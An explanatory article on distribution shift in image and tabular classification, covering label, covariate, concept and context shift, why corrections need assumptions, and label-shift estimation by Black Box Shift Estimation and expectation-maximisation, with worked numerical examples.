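# Context shift and label shift in image classification, and why context is hard to specify

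## What a distribution shift is

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. Image classifiers often face such shifts. For example, a classifier trained on summer photographs may be used in winter, and one trained on equal numbers of pictures per class may be used where some classes are common and others rare. In either case, the error rate its developers measured beforehand may no longer hold.

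In label shift, the classes occur at new rates while the pictures of each class look as they did before. In context shift, the pictures within a class change because the light, the weather, the background or the camera has changed. Label shift has a standard correction, but people often argue that context shift is harder to correct, partly because nobody can list everything that "context" covers.

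### Images, labels and the joint distribution

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of classes. For an image classifier, the input is a long list of numbers. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, for the brightness of red, green and blue light, so a photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 numbers (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, *Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). The letter x stands for this list, and y stands for the label, the class the picture really belongs to. Many classifiers return a probability for each class, say 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the most probable class is the answer.

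To build a classifier that tells cats from dogs, developers collect pictures, people label them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The theory treats the labelled pictures as independent random draws from a joint distribution p(x, y), which assigns a probability (strictly, a density) to every possible pair of an image x and a label y. Nobody can write down p(x, y) for photographs. It stands for the whole process that produced the training set, including which streets the photographers visited, at what hours, with which cameras, and which pictures they threw away.

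The idealisation gives "accuracy" an exact meaning. A classifier's true error is the probability that its answer is wrong for a pair drawn at random from p(x, y). Developers estimate it by counting mistakes on a test set, which consists of labelled pictures not used in training. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a test set of about 10,000 pictures puts the estimate within one percentage point of the true error with 95% confidence. This guarantee applies only to pictures drawn from p.

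A classifier is trained on images and labels from a source distribution, p(x, y), and used on images and labels from a target distribution, q(x, y). A distribution shift is any case in which q(x, y) differs from p(x, y). *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives "dataset shift" and "domain shift" as other names for it.

The developer usually has labelled source images but only unlabelled target images. Target images are plentiful, since a camera in the field produces them all day, but labelling them takes time and money. The developer can therefore learn a good deal about p(x, y) and about q(x), the distribution of target images, but cannot directly observe how target labels relate to target images.

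### Label, covariate and concept shift

Two joint distributions can differ in endlessly many ways, and the bare definition gives no help in telling them apart. The usual way to sort the differences is to split the joint distribution into two factors and ask which factor has changed. Probability theory allows two such splits:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y)

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The upper line describes drawing a class first and then a picture of that class. p(y) gives the class frequencies, and p(x|y) is the distribution of pictures within one class. The lower line describes drawing a picture first and then its label. p(x) is the distribution of all pictures, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given picture. Both lines describe the same distribution, but one may suit a problem better, depending on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

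Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same, so the target distribution is q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) illustrates it with handwriting. A classifier learns from the digits 0 to 9 and then has to read binary numbers by the same writers. The digits 2 to 9 no longer appear, but the zeros and ones look the same as before. The paper lists eight names for this shift in the literature, including "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "class-prior change".

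In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not, so q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x). The name comes from statistics, where inputs are called "covariates". Zhang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. The cartoons look very different from the photographs, but the correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat". Mohseni and colleagues count changes in weather and lighting as covariate shift.

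Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Soft drinks have different names in different parts of the United States, so the right label for the same picture of a bottle depends on where the user lives. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of news articles, which are local or world news depending on the town where the newspaper appears.

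The remaining factor is p(x|y), the distribution of pictures within a class. *Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications* (2023) calls a change in this factor "conditional shift". Context shift is an example, since bicycles at night produce different pixel values from bicycles at noon. It can also be a covariate shift. More night photographs change both p(x|y) and p(x), but p(y|x) stays the same if every picture keeps its proper label.

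A shift can fit two definitions because each definition fixes only some of the four factors. González and colleagues point out that papers often don't say what happens to the rest. Some of the missing information can be inferred from what is given. For example, if bicycles become more common and still look the same, a larger share of the pictures must show bicycles, so label shift changes p(x) too, unless the classes are impossible to tell apart.

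Label shift usually changes p(y|x). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) explain this with pneumonia in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. An outbreak is a label shift because it changes how many people have the disease without changing its symptoms. Suppose the only input is whether a patient coughs, and patients with pneumonia are ten times as likely to cough as other patients. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has about a 1% chance of having it. When 5% have it, the chance is about 34%. A classifier that learned the old probabilities will therefore underestimate the chance of pneumonia during the outbreak.

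The exception is when the input determines the label with certainty. A picture that clearly shows a bicycle still shows one if bicycles become rare. When every picture is that clear, p(y|x) is always zero or one, so a change in class frequencies doesn't affect it, and the shift meets the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. González and colleagues construct such a case from two classes whose input values lie in separate intervals. They exclude it by adding to their definition of covariate shift the requirement that p(x|y) changes.

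The definitions are still changing. Checking whether p(y|x) has changed means comparing the labels of the same input in source and target, which only makes sense for inputs that can occur in both. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the existing definition of a change in p(y|x) as ill-defined and proposes a replacement. It pairs source inputs with target inputs by optimal transport, a technique that matches two distributions while keeping paired points as close as possible overall, and then compares labels across each pair. The older definitions are still in common use and work well enough for most purposes.

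### Why every correction needs an assumption

No method can use labelled source images and unlabelled target images to work out what has changed and adjust the classifier without some assumption about what has stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues show why with an extreme case in which the distribution of animal pictures stays exactly the same, but everything formerly called a cat now counts as a dog, and vice versa. In symbols, q(x) = p(x), while q(y|x) = 1 − p(y|x).

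In one possible world nothing has changed, and in another all the target labels have flipped. The flip does not change the pictures, so a correction method receives the same labelled source pictures and the same unlabelled target pictures in both worlds, and must produce the same classifier. If that classifier is right for 95% of target pictures in the unchanged world, it is right for 5% in the flipped one. Its average accuracy over the two worlds is 50%, the same as random guessing, and this average is the same for any classifier.

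Realistic shifts can cause trouble too, not only implausible ones such as cats turning into dogs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a much more ordinary situation, in which the same unlabelled target data fit both a label shift and a covariate shift.

Suppose that a classifier answers "dog" if the animal wears a collar and "cat" if it doesn't. In the source, half the animals are dogs, and 90% of the dogs and 30% of the cats wear collars. Collars therefore appear in 60% of the pictures, and the classifier is right 80% of the time. In the target, collars appear in 78% of the pictures, an increase that could have more than one cause.

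Perhaps there are more dogs. If dogs now make up 80% of the animals and each kind of animal wears collars as often as before, collars should appear in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of pictures, which matches the observed rate. This would be a label shift, and the classifier's accuracy would have risen to 86%.

Alternatively, p(y|x) may have stayed fixed. In the source, 75% of the animals with collars were dogs and 87.5% of those without were cats. If that is still true, the shift is a covariate shift, only about 61% of the target animals are dogs, and the classifier's accuracy has fallen to just under 78%. The unlabelled pictures are identical under both explanations, so we can't tell from them, however many we have, whether the classifier has become better or worse.

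Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, the source distribution and the target images determine the target accuracy only if, together with the assumptions about the shift, they leave exactly one possible q(y|x). Either of the two standard assumptions achieves this, label shift if the target contains no new class and covariate shift if it contains no new kind of input. But a method built on one assumption can give wrong answers when the other is true. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, makes the same point about estimating how common each class is in the target, which is an "ill-posed problem" without restrictions on the joint distributions under consideration.

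How strong an assumption is needed depends on which factor has changed. If p(x|y) is fixed, only a few class frequencies are unknown. If p(x|y) can change freely, then according to *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020), labelled source data and unlabelled target images do not in general determine the new p(x|y), and a further constraint is needed.

These results apply to a developer who has no target labels. Labelling a few hundred target pictures would quickly settle the question about the collars, but it would cost money, and the target distribution might have shifted again by the time the labels were ready. No theorem confirms that an assumption holds in a given case, and González and colleagues concede that an unchanging p(x|y) is hard to verify in practice.

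### An example: cars and bicycles

Consider a classifier that tells cars from bicycles. Half of its training images show cars and half show bicycles, and 10% of the images in each class were taken at night. In daytime images, the classifier recognises 95% of both cars and bicycles. In night images, it recognises 90% of the cars, because their headlights make them easier to identify, but only 50% of the bicycles.

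Take 2,000 fresh images in the same proportions as the training set. Of the 1,000 cars, 900 appear by day and 100 at night, and the classifier recognises 855 and 90 of them, or 945 in all. The bicycles split the same way, and it recognises 855 by day and 50 at night, which makes 905. A confusion matrix sets out such counts, with one column for each true class and one row for each answer:

| Classifier's answer | True cars | True bicycles |
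|---|---|---|
| "Car" | 945 | 95 |
| "Bicycle" | 55 | 905 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A classifier's recall for a class is the share of that class's images that it labels correctly. Here recall is 94.5% for cars and 90.5% for bicycles. Authors scale the matrix in different ways, and Lipton and colleagues use two versions. One divides every count by the total number of images, which gives the probability of each combination of answer and true class. The other divides each count by its column's total, which puts the recalls on the diagonal.

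Accuracy is the average of the recalls, weighted by class frequency: 0.5 × 94.5% + 0.5 × 90.5% = 92.5%. This average does not show that night-time bicycles, which make up 5% of the images, account for 50 of the 150 mistakes. It also does not show that the classifier mistakes bicycles for cars more often than the reverse, so it answers "car" 1,040 times when there are 1,000 cars.

The 2,000 images fall into four groups: 900 cars by day, 100 cars at night, 900 bicycles by day and 100 bicycles at night. A target distribution may contain the same groups in other proportions. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this as "sub-population shift". If bicycles become more common, but one in ten of them still appears at night and each group looks as it did before, this is a label shift. Recall is an average over the images of a single class, so the recall for each class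 stays the same, and accuracy changes only because bicycles now have more weight in the average. If night images become more common within each class instead, p(x|y) changes, and the recall for bicycles falls from 90.5% towards 50%, even if the numbers of cars and bicycles remain equal.

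## How the definition differs between tables and images

Label, covariate and concept shift have the same definitions whether x is a photograph or a row of a table. A particular shift is often much easier to describe in a table, though, because each column has a name and a meaning. If the people in the target are older than those in the source, for example, the developer can report that the mean age rose from 38 to 45. An image has no single number that represents age, weather or time of day.

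### The same change in both forms

Suppose a city monitors a junction with road sensors and a camera. The sensors fill a table with one row per vehicle and columns for its length, its speed and whether it passed by day or at night. The camera photographs the same vehicles. One classifier uses the table to tell cars from bicycles, and another uses the photographs. In each class, 10% of the vehicles passed at night in the source data and 40% in the target data.

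In the table, the change appears in a single column, where the share of rows marked "night" rises from 10% to 40%. The developer can compare the night rows in the source and target to check whether anything else has changed, such as the speed of the cars.

In the photographs, darkness changes most of the 120,000 numbers at once. Suppose a pixel in the sky has a brightness of about 200 by day and 20 at night, on a scale from 0 to 255. If the share of night photographs rises from 10% to 40%, the pixel's average brightness falls from 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 20 = 182 to 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 20 = 128. Thousands of other pixels get darker by different amounts, while those where headlights tend to appear may get brighter. A value of 20 doesn't always mean night, because a black car at noon can also produce it. If someone turns the camera slightly, the pixel that showed the sky may now show a roof.

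Software can often detect that two sets of images differ, but people may still struggle to say how. In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested this with 60 participants and photographs of faces. Their interface displayed training and test images side by side and drew attention to the test images an algorithm rated most unusual. Participants had 10 to 20 minutes for each set of differences. Across all versions of the interface, 58 of the 60 noticed that the test images contained more hats, but only 9 noticed the difference in neckties. In a table with a column for neckties, anyone could have found that difference by comparing two averages.

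Named columns also let researchers create a chosen type of shift. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) do this in *TAFFY* to produce varied training data for a model that makes predictions from tables. They generate artificial tables and draw rows from them with unequal probabilities. The probability of drawing a row depends only on its label for label shift, and only on its column values for covariate shift. To change p(x|y) alone, they vary the probability by column values separately within each label and keep the label frequencies the same.

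These rules work because the probability of drawing a row multiplies one factor of the joint distribution and leaves the other alone. If w(y) is the relative chance of drawing a row with label y, and w(x) the relative chance of drawing a row with column values x, the new distributions are:

label shift: q(x, y) ∝ w(y) p(y) × p(x|y)

covariate shift: q(x, y) ∝ w(x) p(x) × p(y|x)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". In the traffic table, 10% of the rows are night rows. If each night row is six times as likely to be drawn as a day row, the night share rises to 40%, since 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4.

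The rule for label shift works as well for photographs as for tables, because it needs only the labels. The night rule works for photographs only if somebody has recorded which ones show night. A rule based on pixel values, such as "prefer images whose five-thousandth pixel value is below 30", would select night scenes, but also daytime images with a black car or a shadow at that position.

A different approach for tables is to describe the whole dataset with summary figures. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* (2025) proposes splitting a table into training and test parts so that chosen summary figures differ as much as possible between the two. This gives developers a shifted test set before they have any target data.

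Tables can also lose columns or gain new ones. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, call this a "feature shift" and treat it as distinctive to tables. If a speed sensor breaks, the table loses its speed column, whereas a camera that has become less sensitive still produces a full grid of pixels.

### What causes what

Whether p(x|y) or p(y|x) is likely to stay fixed depends partly on the direction of causation. In causal prediction, the inputs cause the label, as when education and working hours help determine a person's income. In anticausal prediction, the label causes the inputs, as when pneumonia causes coughing, or a bicycle in front of a camera causes the pattern of light the camera records.

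*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the shifts that result when an unrecorded factor, U, differs between source and target. If U affects only the label, and the label causes the inputs, the result is label shift. If U affects only the inputs, and the inputs cause the label, the result is covariate shift. If U directly affects both, it is a confounder, and p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) can all change at once.

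This makes label shift a plausible assumption for many image classifiers. If fuel becomes expensive and more people cycle, the camera sees more bicycles, but the price of fuel doesn't affect how a bicycle reflects light. The argument fails if whatever changed the class frequencies also changed the context. Warm weather, for instance, brings out cyclists and sunshine together. In symbols, with c for context:

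p(x|y) = Σ p(c|y) p(x|y, c)

The distribution of bicycle pictures is a sum over all contexts, so it mixes bicycles by day, at night, in rain and so on. This mixture stays the same only if the proportion of each context within the class, p(c|y), stays the same, or if the contexts happen to look alike.

In tables, the columns are more often causes of the outcome than effects of it. Reddy and colleagues count 11 of 16 benchmark datasets in which the columns cause the outcome. In the other five, causes far outnumber effects. For such tables, there is less reason to expect p(x|y) to stay fixed when p(y) changes.

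For example, suppose 60% of graduates and 20% of other people have a high income, and the share of graduates in the population rises from 30% to 50%. The share of people with a high income then rises from 32% to 40%. Among those people, the share of graduates rises from 56% to 75%, so p(x|y) has changed as well. This violates the assumption behind a label shift correction, even though the only change was that more people had degrees.

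Causal direction depends on the task, not on whether the data is a table or an image. Diagnosing a disease from a table of symptoms is anticausal, because the disease causes the symptoms. Predicting accidents from a photograph of a road junction is at least partly causal, because a bad layout contributes to accidents.

### Columns that nobody recorded

A table contains only what somebody decided to record. If an unrecorded factor U affects the outcome, the probability of a label given the recorded columns is an average over the possible values of U:

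p(y|x) = Σ p(u|x) p(y|x, u)

p(y|x) changes when U becomes more or less common among people with the same x, even if the probability of the label given both x and u is the same everywhere.

In a table that records only education and occupation, all managers with a degree have identical rows. Suppose that 80% of those who speak fluent English earn more than $50,000, and 30% of the others do. If 90% of the managers in the source data are fluent, 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of them earn more than $50,000. If only 20% of those in the target data are fluent, 40% earn that much. A classifier that predicts "more than $50,000" for every such row therefore drops from 75% accuracy to 40%, even though the recorded education and occupation are the same.

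If the table has a column for English fluency, the classifier can predict "more" for fluent speakers and "less" for the rest, which is correct for 79% of these managers in the source and 72% in the target. The probability of each label given all the columns is now the same in both, so recording the missing factor has turned a concept shift into a covariate shift.

The numbers above are invented, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) report a similar real case in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They trained a classifier on 20,000 people from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and applied it in Puerto Rico, where most people speak mainly Spanish. Accuracy dropped by 10.3 percentage points. When they added a column for English proficiency from the census data and retrained the classifier, the drop shrank to 2.1 points. The same column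 made no significant difference for South Dakota. The missing column therefore depends on the target, and a developer may not find out which one it is until the classifier has been used there.

An added column can be useful without being a cause of the outcome. In experiments by Reddy and colleagues, a standard tree-based classifier averaged 69.9% accuracy on target data using only the columns the researchers conservatively classed as causes, and 77.0% using all columns. They attribute the gain to information the extra columns carry about unrecorded causes. They also prove, under their assumptions, that adding such columns reduces the change in p(y|x) but increases the changes in p(x) and p(x|y).

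### Which shifts dominate in real tables

Liu and colleagues compared 22 learning methods on five tabular datasets. Four were split mainly by place, and the fifth, on health insurance, was split by both state and year. For each pair of source and target, they asked how much of the drop in accuracy came from a change in p(x) and how much from a change in p(y|x), which they call a "Y|X-shift".

To separate a change in the mix of rows from a change in the relation between columns and labels, they used a method that concentrates on rows common to both places. It weights each possible row x in proportion to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), which is large only if x is frequent in both. If the classifier does worse on the target even when the mix of rows is the same, the relation between columns and labels must differ. The method attributes the rest of the drop in performance to the change in the mix of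 rows, p(x). It requires labelled data from the target, and it suits tables with few columns, such as theirs, which had 7 to 47. Full-size photographs almost never match exactly, and ratios of probabilities estimated from thousands of pixels are unreliable.

Of the 169 pairs in which accuracy dropped by more than 8 points, 87.2% owed over half of the drop to concept shift. (The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 80%.) The researchers also picked out seven cases to show the range:

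| Prediction | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
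| Public health insurance | New York in 2010, New York in 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger, mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers created the last case by changing the mix of ages within one state, because they found few natural examples in which a change in p(x) was the main cause. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues), a revision from August 2025, extends the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and concept shift is still the most common kind.

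TableShift is a collection of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from finance, education, public policy, healthcare and voting. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) chose tasks in which well-tuned classifiers did measurably worse on the target, and tested 19 methods on them. The gap in accuracy for the best standard classifier ranged from about 1 point, for predicting income in another region, to 34 points, for predicting whether pupils at other schools would answer the next question correctly.

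Across tasks and methods, the gap had a correlation of 0.71 with the change in p(y), where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. It had no clear relation with the changes in p(x) or p(y|x). Source accuracy and the change in p(y) together explained more than 99% of the variation in target accuracy.

This doesn't show that the 15 tasks are cases of label shift. Gardner and colleagues use that name for any change in p(y), whether or not p(x|y) stays fixed. In the managers example, the share with a high income fell from 75% to 40%, which is a large change in p(y), but a change in p(y|x) caused it. The methods designed for label shift didn't close the gaps either, and often reduced accuracy. But this may be weak evidence about methods that estimate the target's class frequencies, because no method in the study received target data.

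The findings still don't fully agree, since Gardner and colleagues also measured changes in p(y|x) directly. This may be partly because they tested whether tasks with larger changes had larger gaps, whereas Liu and colleagues divided up the drop within each pair. Fifteen tasks are also few for such a comparison, and the four with the largest changes in p(y) stand well apart from the rest.

Reddy and colleagues remeasured eight of the TableShift datasets and found changes in p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) in all of them. They take this as a sign of hidden confounding. The evidence is weak because the test only shows whether each change differs from zero, and two real populations are almost never exactly alike. The changes can also arise without a hidden common cause. For example, if one state gives food stamps to more people at a given income than another state does, p(y|x) differs between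 the states even if no hidden factor affects both income and food stamps.

### Whether a clear image settles its label

Liu and colleagues expect strong concept shifts to be less likely in images, because the pixels usually contain most of the information needed for the label. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, draw the same contrast and attribute the concept shifts in tables to missing variables. They analysed 7,650 source-target pairs, all from tables, as were the 169 pairs of Liu and colleagues. The counts therefore support what both papers say about tables, but the claim about images needs a separate argument.

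The claim is hard to dispute for a sharp daytime photograph of a bicycle, but easier to dispute for a dark picture. Suppose a night image shows only a small white light, which could be a bicycle lamp or a car with a broken headlight, and that 20% of bicycles and 2% of cars produce such a picture at night. If both classes are equally common and equally likely to appear at night, the chance that the picture shows a bicycle is 20 / (20 + 2), or about 91%. If bicycles make up only 5% of the traffic, the chance is about 34%. The light is the same kind of clue as the cough in the pneumonia example.

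A change in context can have the same effect. If the share of night images rises from 10% to 40% in both classes, the chance remains 91%, because there are four times as many unclear pictures of each kind. If the share rises only for cars, the chance falls to about 71%. Context shift therefore does not change p(y|x) for clear pictures, but it can for unclear ones.

Blurring an image has much the same effect as deleting columns from a table. Many different sharp pictures become the same blurred picture, so the probability of "bicycle" given the blurred picture is an average over all the sharp pictures that could have produced it. An upright smudge in the distance may nearly always be a cyclist in one city but often be a very small car in another. The lost detail acts as the unrecorded factor U, and p(y|x) changes with the mix of sharp pictures that produce x.

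A sharp picture can still be ambiguous if it is unclear what the classes mean, and more pixels wouldn't help. A pedal-powered vehicle with four wheels, a roof and a windscreen may be a bicycle under one city's rules and a car under another's. A photograph of a car with a bicycle on its roof could have either label, depending on the instructions given to labelers. Liu and colleagues allow for part of this problem by making an exception for severe "labeling noise", or frequent errors or inconsistencies in the labels.

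How far the claim holds for a whole dataset depends on how many of its pictures are unclear. A roadside camera in winter may produce many unclear pictures, while a product catalogue may contain almost none. The claim also assumes that the label describes something visible. When a hospital uses X-ray images to predict which patients will return within a month, the outcome also depends on home care and medication, which the images don't show.

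### Wide tables and annotated images

The contrast between tables and images is really between inputs with a few meaningful numbers and inputs with many numbers that mean little on their own. Gardner and colleagues make a similar distinction between structured features extracted from raw data, such as counts and survey answers, and raw signals such as pixel values. Some tables are closer to images. A table of gene activity may have a named column for each of some 20,000 genes, but a new laboratory procedure can shift thousands of the values slightly at once. Such a change can't be described as simply as "average age rose". The benchmark tables of Liu and colleagues have at most 47 columns, so they can't show how common each kind of shift is in data like this.

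Images can also come with columns of recorded attributes. The faces in the study by Olson and colleagues come from the CelebA collection, which records 40 attributes for each picture, including neckties. With these records, the difference that 51 of 60 people missed would have been easy to find. If no records exist, software may be able to suggest a description. *GSCLIP* (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022) describes a system that compares two sets of images and proposes sentences about how they differ. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2023) instead uses simple, readable transformations that turn the source distribution into the target distribution, and applies them to tables, text and images.

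## Label shift: when class frequencies change

If the distribution of images within each class stays the same, one number per class describes the whole shift. This number is the importance weight, w(y) = q(y) / p(y), the frequency of the class in the target divided by its frequency in the source. Suppose bicycles fall from 50% of the traffic to 20%, and cars rise from 50% to 80%. The weight for bicycles is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the weight for cars is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6.

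Rewriting the definition of label shift shows why the weights are enough:

q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y) = w(y) p(y) p(x|y) = w(y) p(x, y)

A developer who knows the weights can turn any average over source images into an average over target images by counting each car 1.6 times and each bicycle 0.4 times. A problem with k classes has k weights, however many pixels the images have. The target frequencies must add up to 100%, so a two-class problem has only one unknown.

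### Working back from the classifier's answers

Without target labels, the simplest way to estimate class frequencies is to count the classifier's predictions, but this gives a biased result. The classifier from the earlier example correctly classifies 90.5% of bicycles and misclassifies 5.5% of cars as bicycles. If 20% of the target images show bicycles and the rest show cars, it classifies 0.2 × 90.5% + 0.8 × 5.5% = 22.5% of them as bicycles. If there were no bicycles, it would still classify 5.5% of the images as bicycles.

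Black Box Shift Estimation, the method of Lipton and colleagues, works back from the reported rate to the true one. It treats the classifier as a black box, using its answers but not its internal numbers. Write ŷ for the classifier's answer. The classifier gives the same answer to the same image wherever the image comes from. If bicycles look the same in the target as in the source, it must therefore recognise the same share of them, and likewise for every other combination of answer and true class:

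q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y)

The rate of each answer in the target is a sum over the true classes:

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y) = Σ p(ŷ, y) w(y)

The developer can measure q(ŷ) by running the classifier on unlabelled target images, and p(ŷ, y) from the confusion matrix on labelled source images. Only the weights are unknown. There is one equation for each possible answer, so k classes give k equations with k unknowns. In the example, dividing the counts in the confusion matrix by 2,000 gives:

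0.4725 w(car) + 0.0475 w(bicycle) = 0.775

0.0275 w(car) + 0.4525 w(bicycle) = 0.225

The solution is w(car) = 1.6 and w(bicycle) = 0.4. Multiplying each weight by the source frequency of 50% gives 80% cars and 20% bicycles. For two classes there is a shortcut, which subtracts the false alarms and then allows for the bicycles that the classifier missed:

(22.5% − 5.5%) / (90.5% − 5.5%) = 20%

Epidemiologists published a version of this estimator in 1966 to compare screening tests. Lipton and colleagues learned of that work after submitting their paper, which added a proof of how accurate the estimator is and applied it to images.

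A developer can also use these equations to detect label shift. If p(x|y) is fixed and the equations have a unique solution, the rate at which the classifier gives each answer changes only when the class frequencies change. The developer can therefore use an ordinary statistical test to compare the classifier's answers on source and target images. A significant difference shows that something has changed, but the change may not be a label shift.

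### The accuracy on the target

The developer can now calculate the classifier's accuracy on the target without labelling a single target image, by averaging the recalls with the new class frequencies:

0.8 × 94.5% + 0.2 × 90.5% = 93.7%

Accuracy has risen from 92.5% because the target contains more cars, which this classifier labels more accurately than bicycles. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* gives the general rule that, with two classes, accuracy changes linearly with the frequency of either one. Here it equals 94.5% minus 4 percentage points times the share of bicycles, so it stays between 90.5% and 94.5% for any mix of the two.

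Overall accuracy can rise while a particular label becomes less reliable. In the source, 94% of the images that the classifier labels as bicycles show bicycles. In the target, it correctly labels 18.1% of all images as bicycles and mislabels cars as bicycles in another 4.4%, so only 80% of its bicycle labels are correct.

### How far off the estimate may be

The calculation above used exact rates, but a developer has to estimate them from a limited number of images. With 1,000 target images, the observed rate of "bicycle" answers would typically lie within about 2.6 percentage points of 22.5%. Dividing by the 0.85 in the shortcut gives a margin of about 3 points around the true 20%. With 100 images, the margin is nearly 10 points. These figures ignore any error in the recalls, which are also estimated from a sample.

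A much worse classifier makes the estimate more sensitive to errors in the observed rate because the denominator is smaller. If a classifier answers "bicycle" for 55% of bicycles and 45% of cars, the denominator is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so an error of 1 point in the observed rate becomes an error of 10 points in the estimate.

Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound. Given enough source images, the squared error of the estimated weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

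(1 / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here n is the number of labelled source images, m is the number of unlabelled target images and k is the number of classes. ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, is 2.72 in the example, but it would exceed 2,500 if bicycles rose from 1% of the source to 50% of the target. The paper therefore recommends training on equal numbers of images per class if developers can choose.

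The remaining symbol, σ, is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which measures how well the classifier separates the classes it confuses most. It is zero if the classifier cannot distinguish some of the classes. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the frequency of the rarest class, which is 0.5 in the example. For the actual classifier, it is 0.42. If all the images were night images, on which the classifier recognises 90% of cars and 50% of bicycles, σ would be 0.18 and 1 / σ² would be about five times as large.

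The bound has no term for the number of pixels because the classifier reduces each image to a single answer, and the method only compares how often each answer occurs. Larger images can still make it harder to train a good classifier, which would lower σ.

### The experiments on images

Lipton and colleagues first tested their detection method on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They removed some of the fives from the training and validation images, then compared a small neural network's predictions on the validation and test images. With half the fives missing, their method detected the shift more reliably than a standard method that compared the images themselves. When nothing had changed, its false alarm rate stayed within the chosen significance level.

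To test estimation, they drew random class frequencies for the target and compared their method, Black Box Shift Estimation, with kernel mean matching, an earlier method that tries to match the distributions of whole images. The running time of kernel mean matching grows with the cube of the number of images, so they could run it on at most about 8,000. Up to that size, its errors shrank more slowly than those of Black Box Shift Estimation as the number of images grew. Black Box Shift Estimation did worse on very small datasets, because it uses half of the labelled images to train the classifier and the other half to measure the confusion matrix.

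The last experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. The researchers retrained the classifier with the estimated weights, giving more influence to images from classes that had become more common. This improved its predictions under label shift. The network was small, and later work has found that weighted training has much less effect on large ones.

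The researchers created all these shifts artificially by sampling images according to their labels, which guaranteed that p(x|y) stayed fixed. The experiments show that the method works when its main assumption is true, but not how often that assumption is true in practice.

### Correcting the outputs

Developers can also adjust a classifier to the new class frequencies without training it again. If it returns a probability for each class, they multiply each probability by the weight of the class and rescale the results to add up to one:

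q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σ w(y′) p(y′|x)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. Suppose the classifier gives an unclear picture a 60% chance of showing a bicycle and a 40% chance of showing a car. After the shift, the bicycle gets 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the car gets 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives a 27% chance of a bicycle, so the classifier's answer changes from "bicycle" to "car".

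An original output of 80% becomes exactly 50%. For two classes, the correction is therefore the same as raising the threshold for answering "bicycle" from 50% to 80%. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) explains this through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an image is among bicycles than among cars. The ratio depends only on p(x|y), which does not change under label shift, so only the threshold needs to change. As images arrive one by one, the paper's method updates its estimate of the class frequencies and adjusts the threshold.

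The threshold should also depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a bicycle is four times as bad as mistaking a car for one, this exactly offsets the lower frequency of bicycles in this example, and the best threshold goes back to 50%. A correction that maximises accuracy alone would miss more bicycles than before.

### The expectation-maximisation method

The developer needs the new class frequencies to correct the outputs. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate the frequencies and correct the outputs in the same procedure. They use expectation-maximisation, a general technique for fitting a model when some of the data are missing, to look for the class frequencies that make the observed target images most probable. Here the missing data are the target labels.

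The procedure starts with the source class frequencies as its estimate of the target frequencies. It corrects the output for every target image with the formula above, averages the corrected outputs to get a new estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing.

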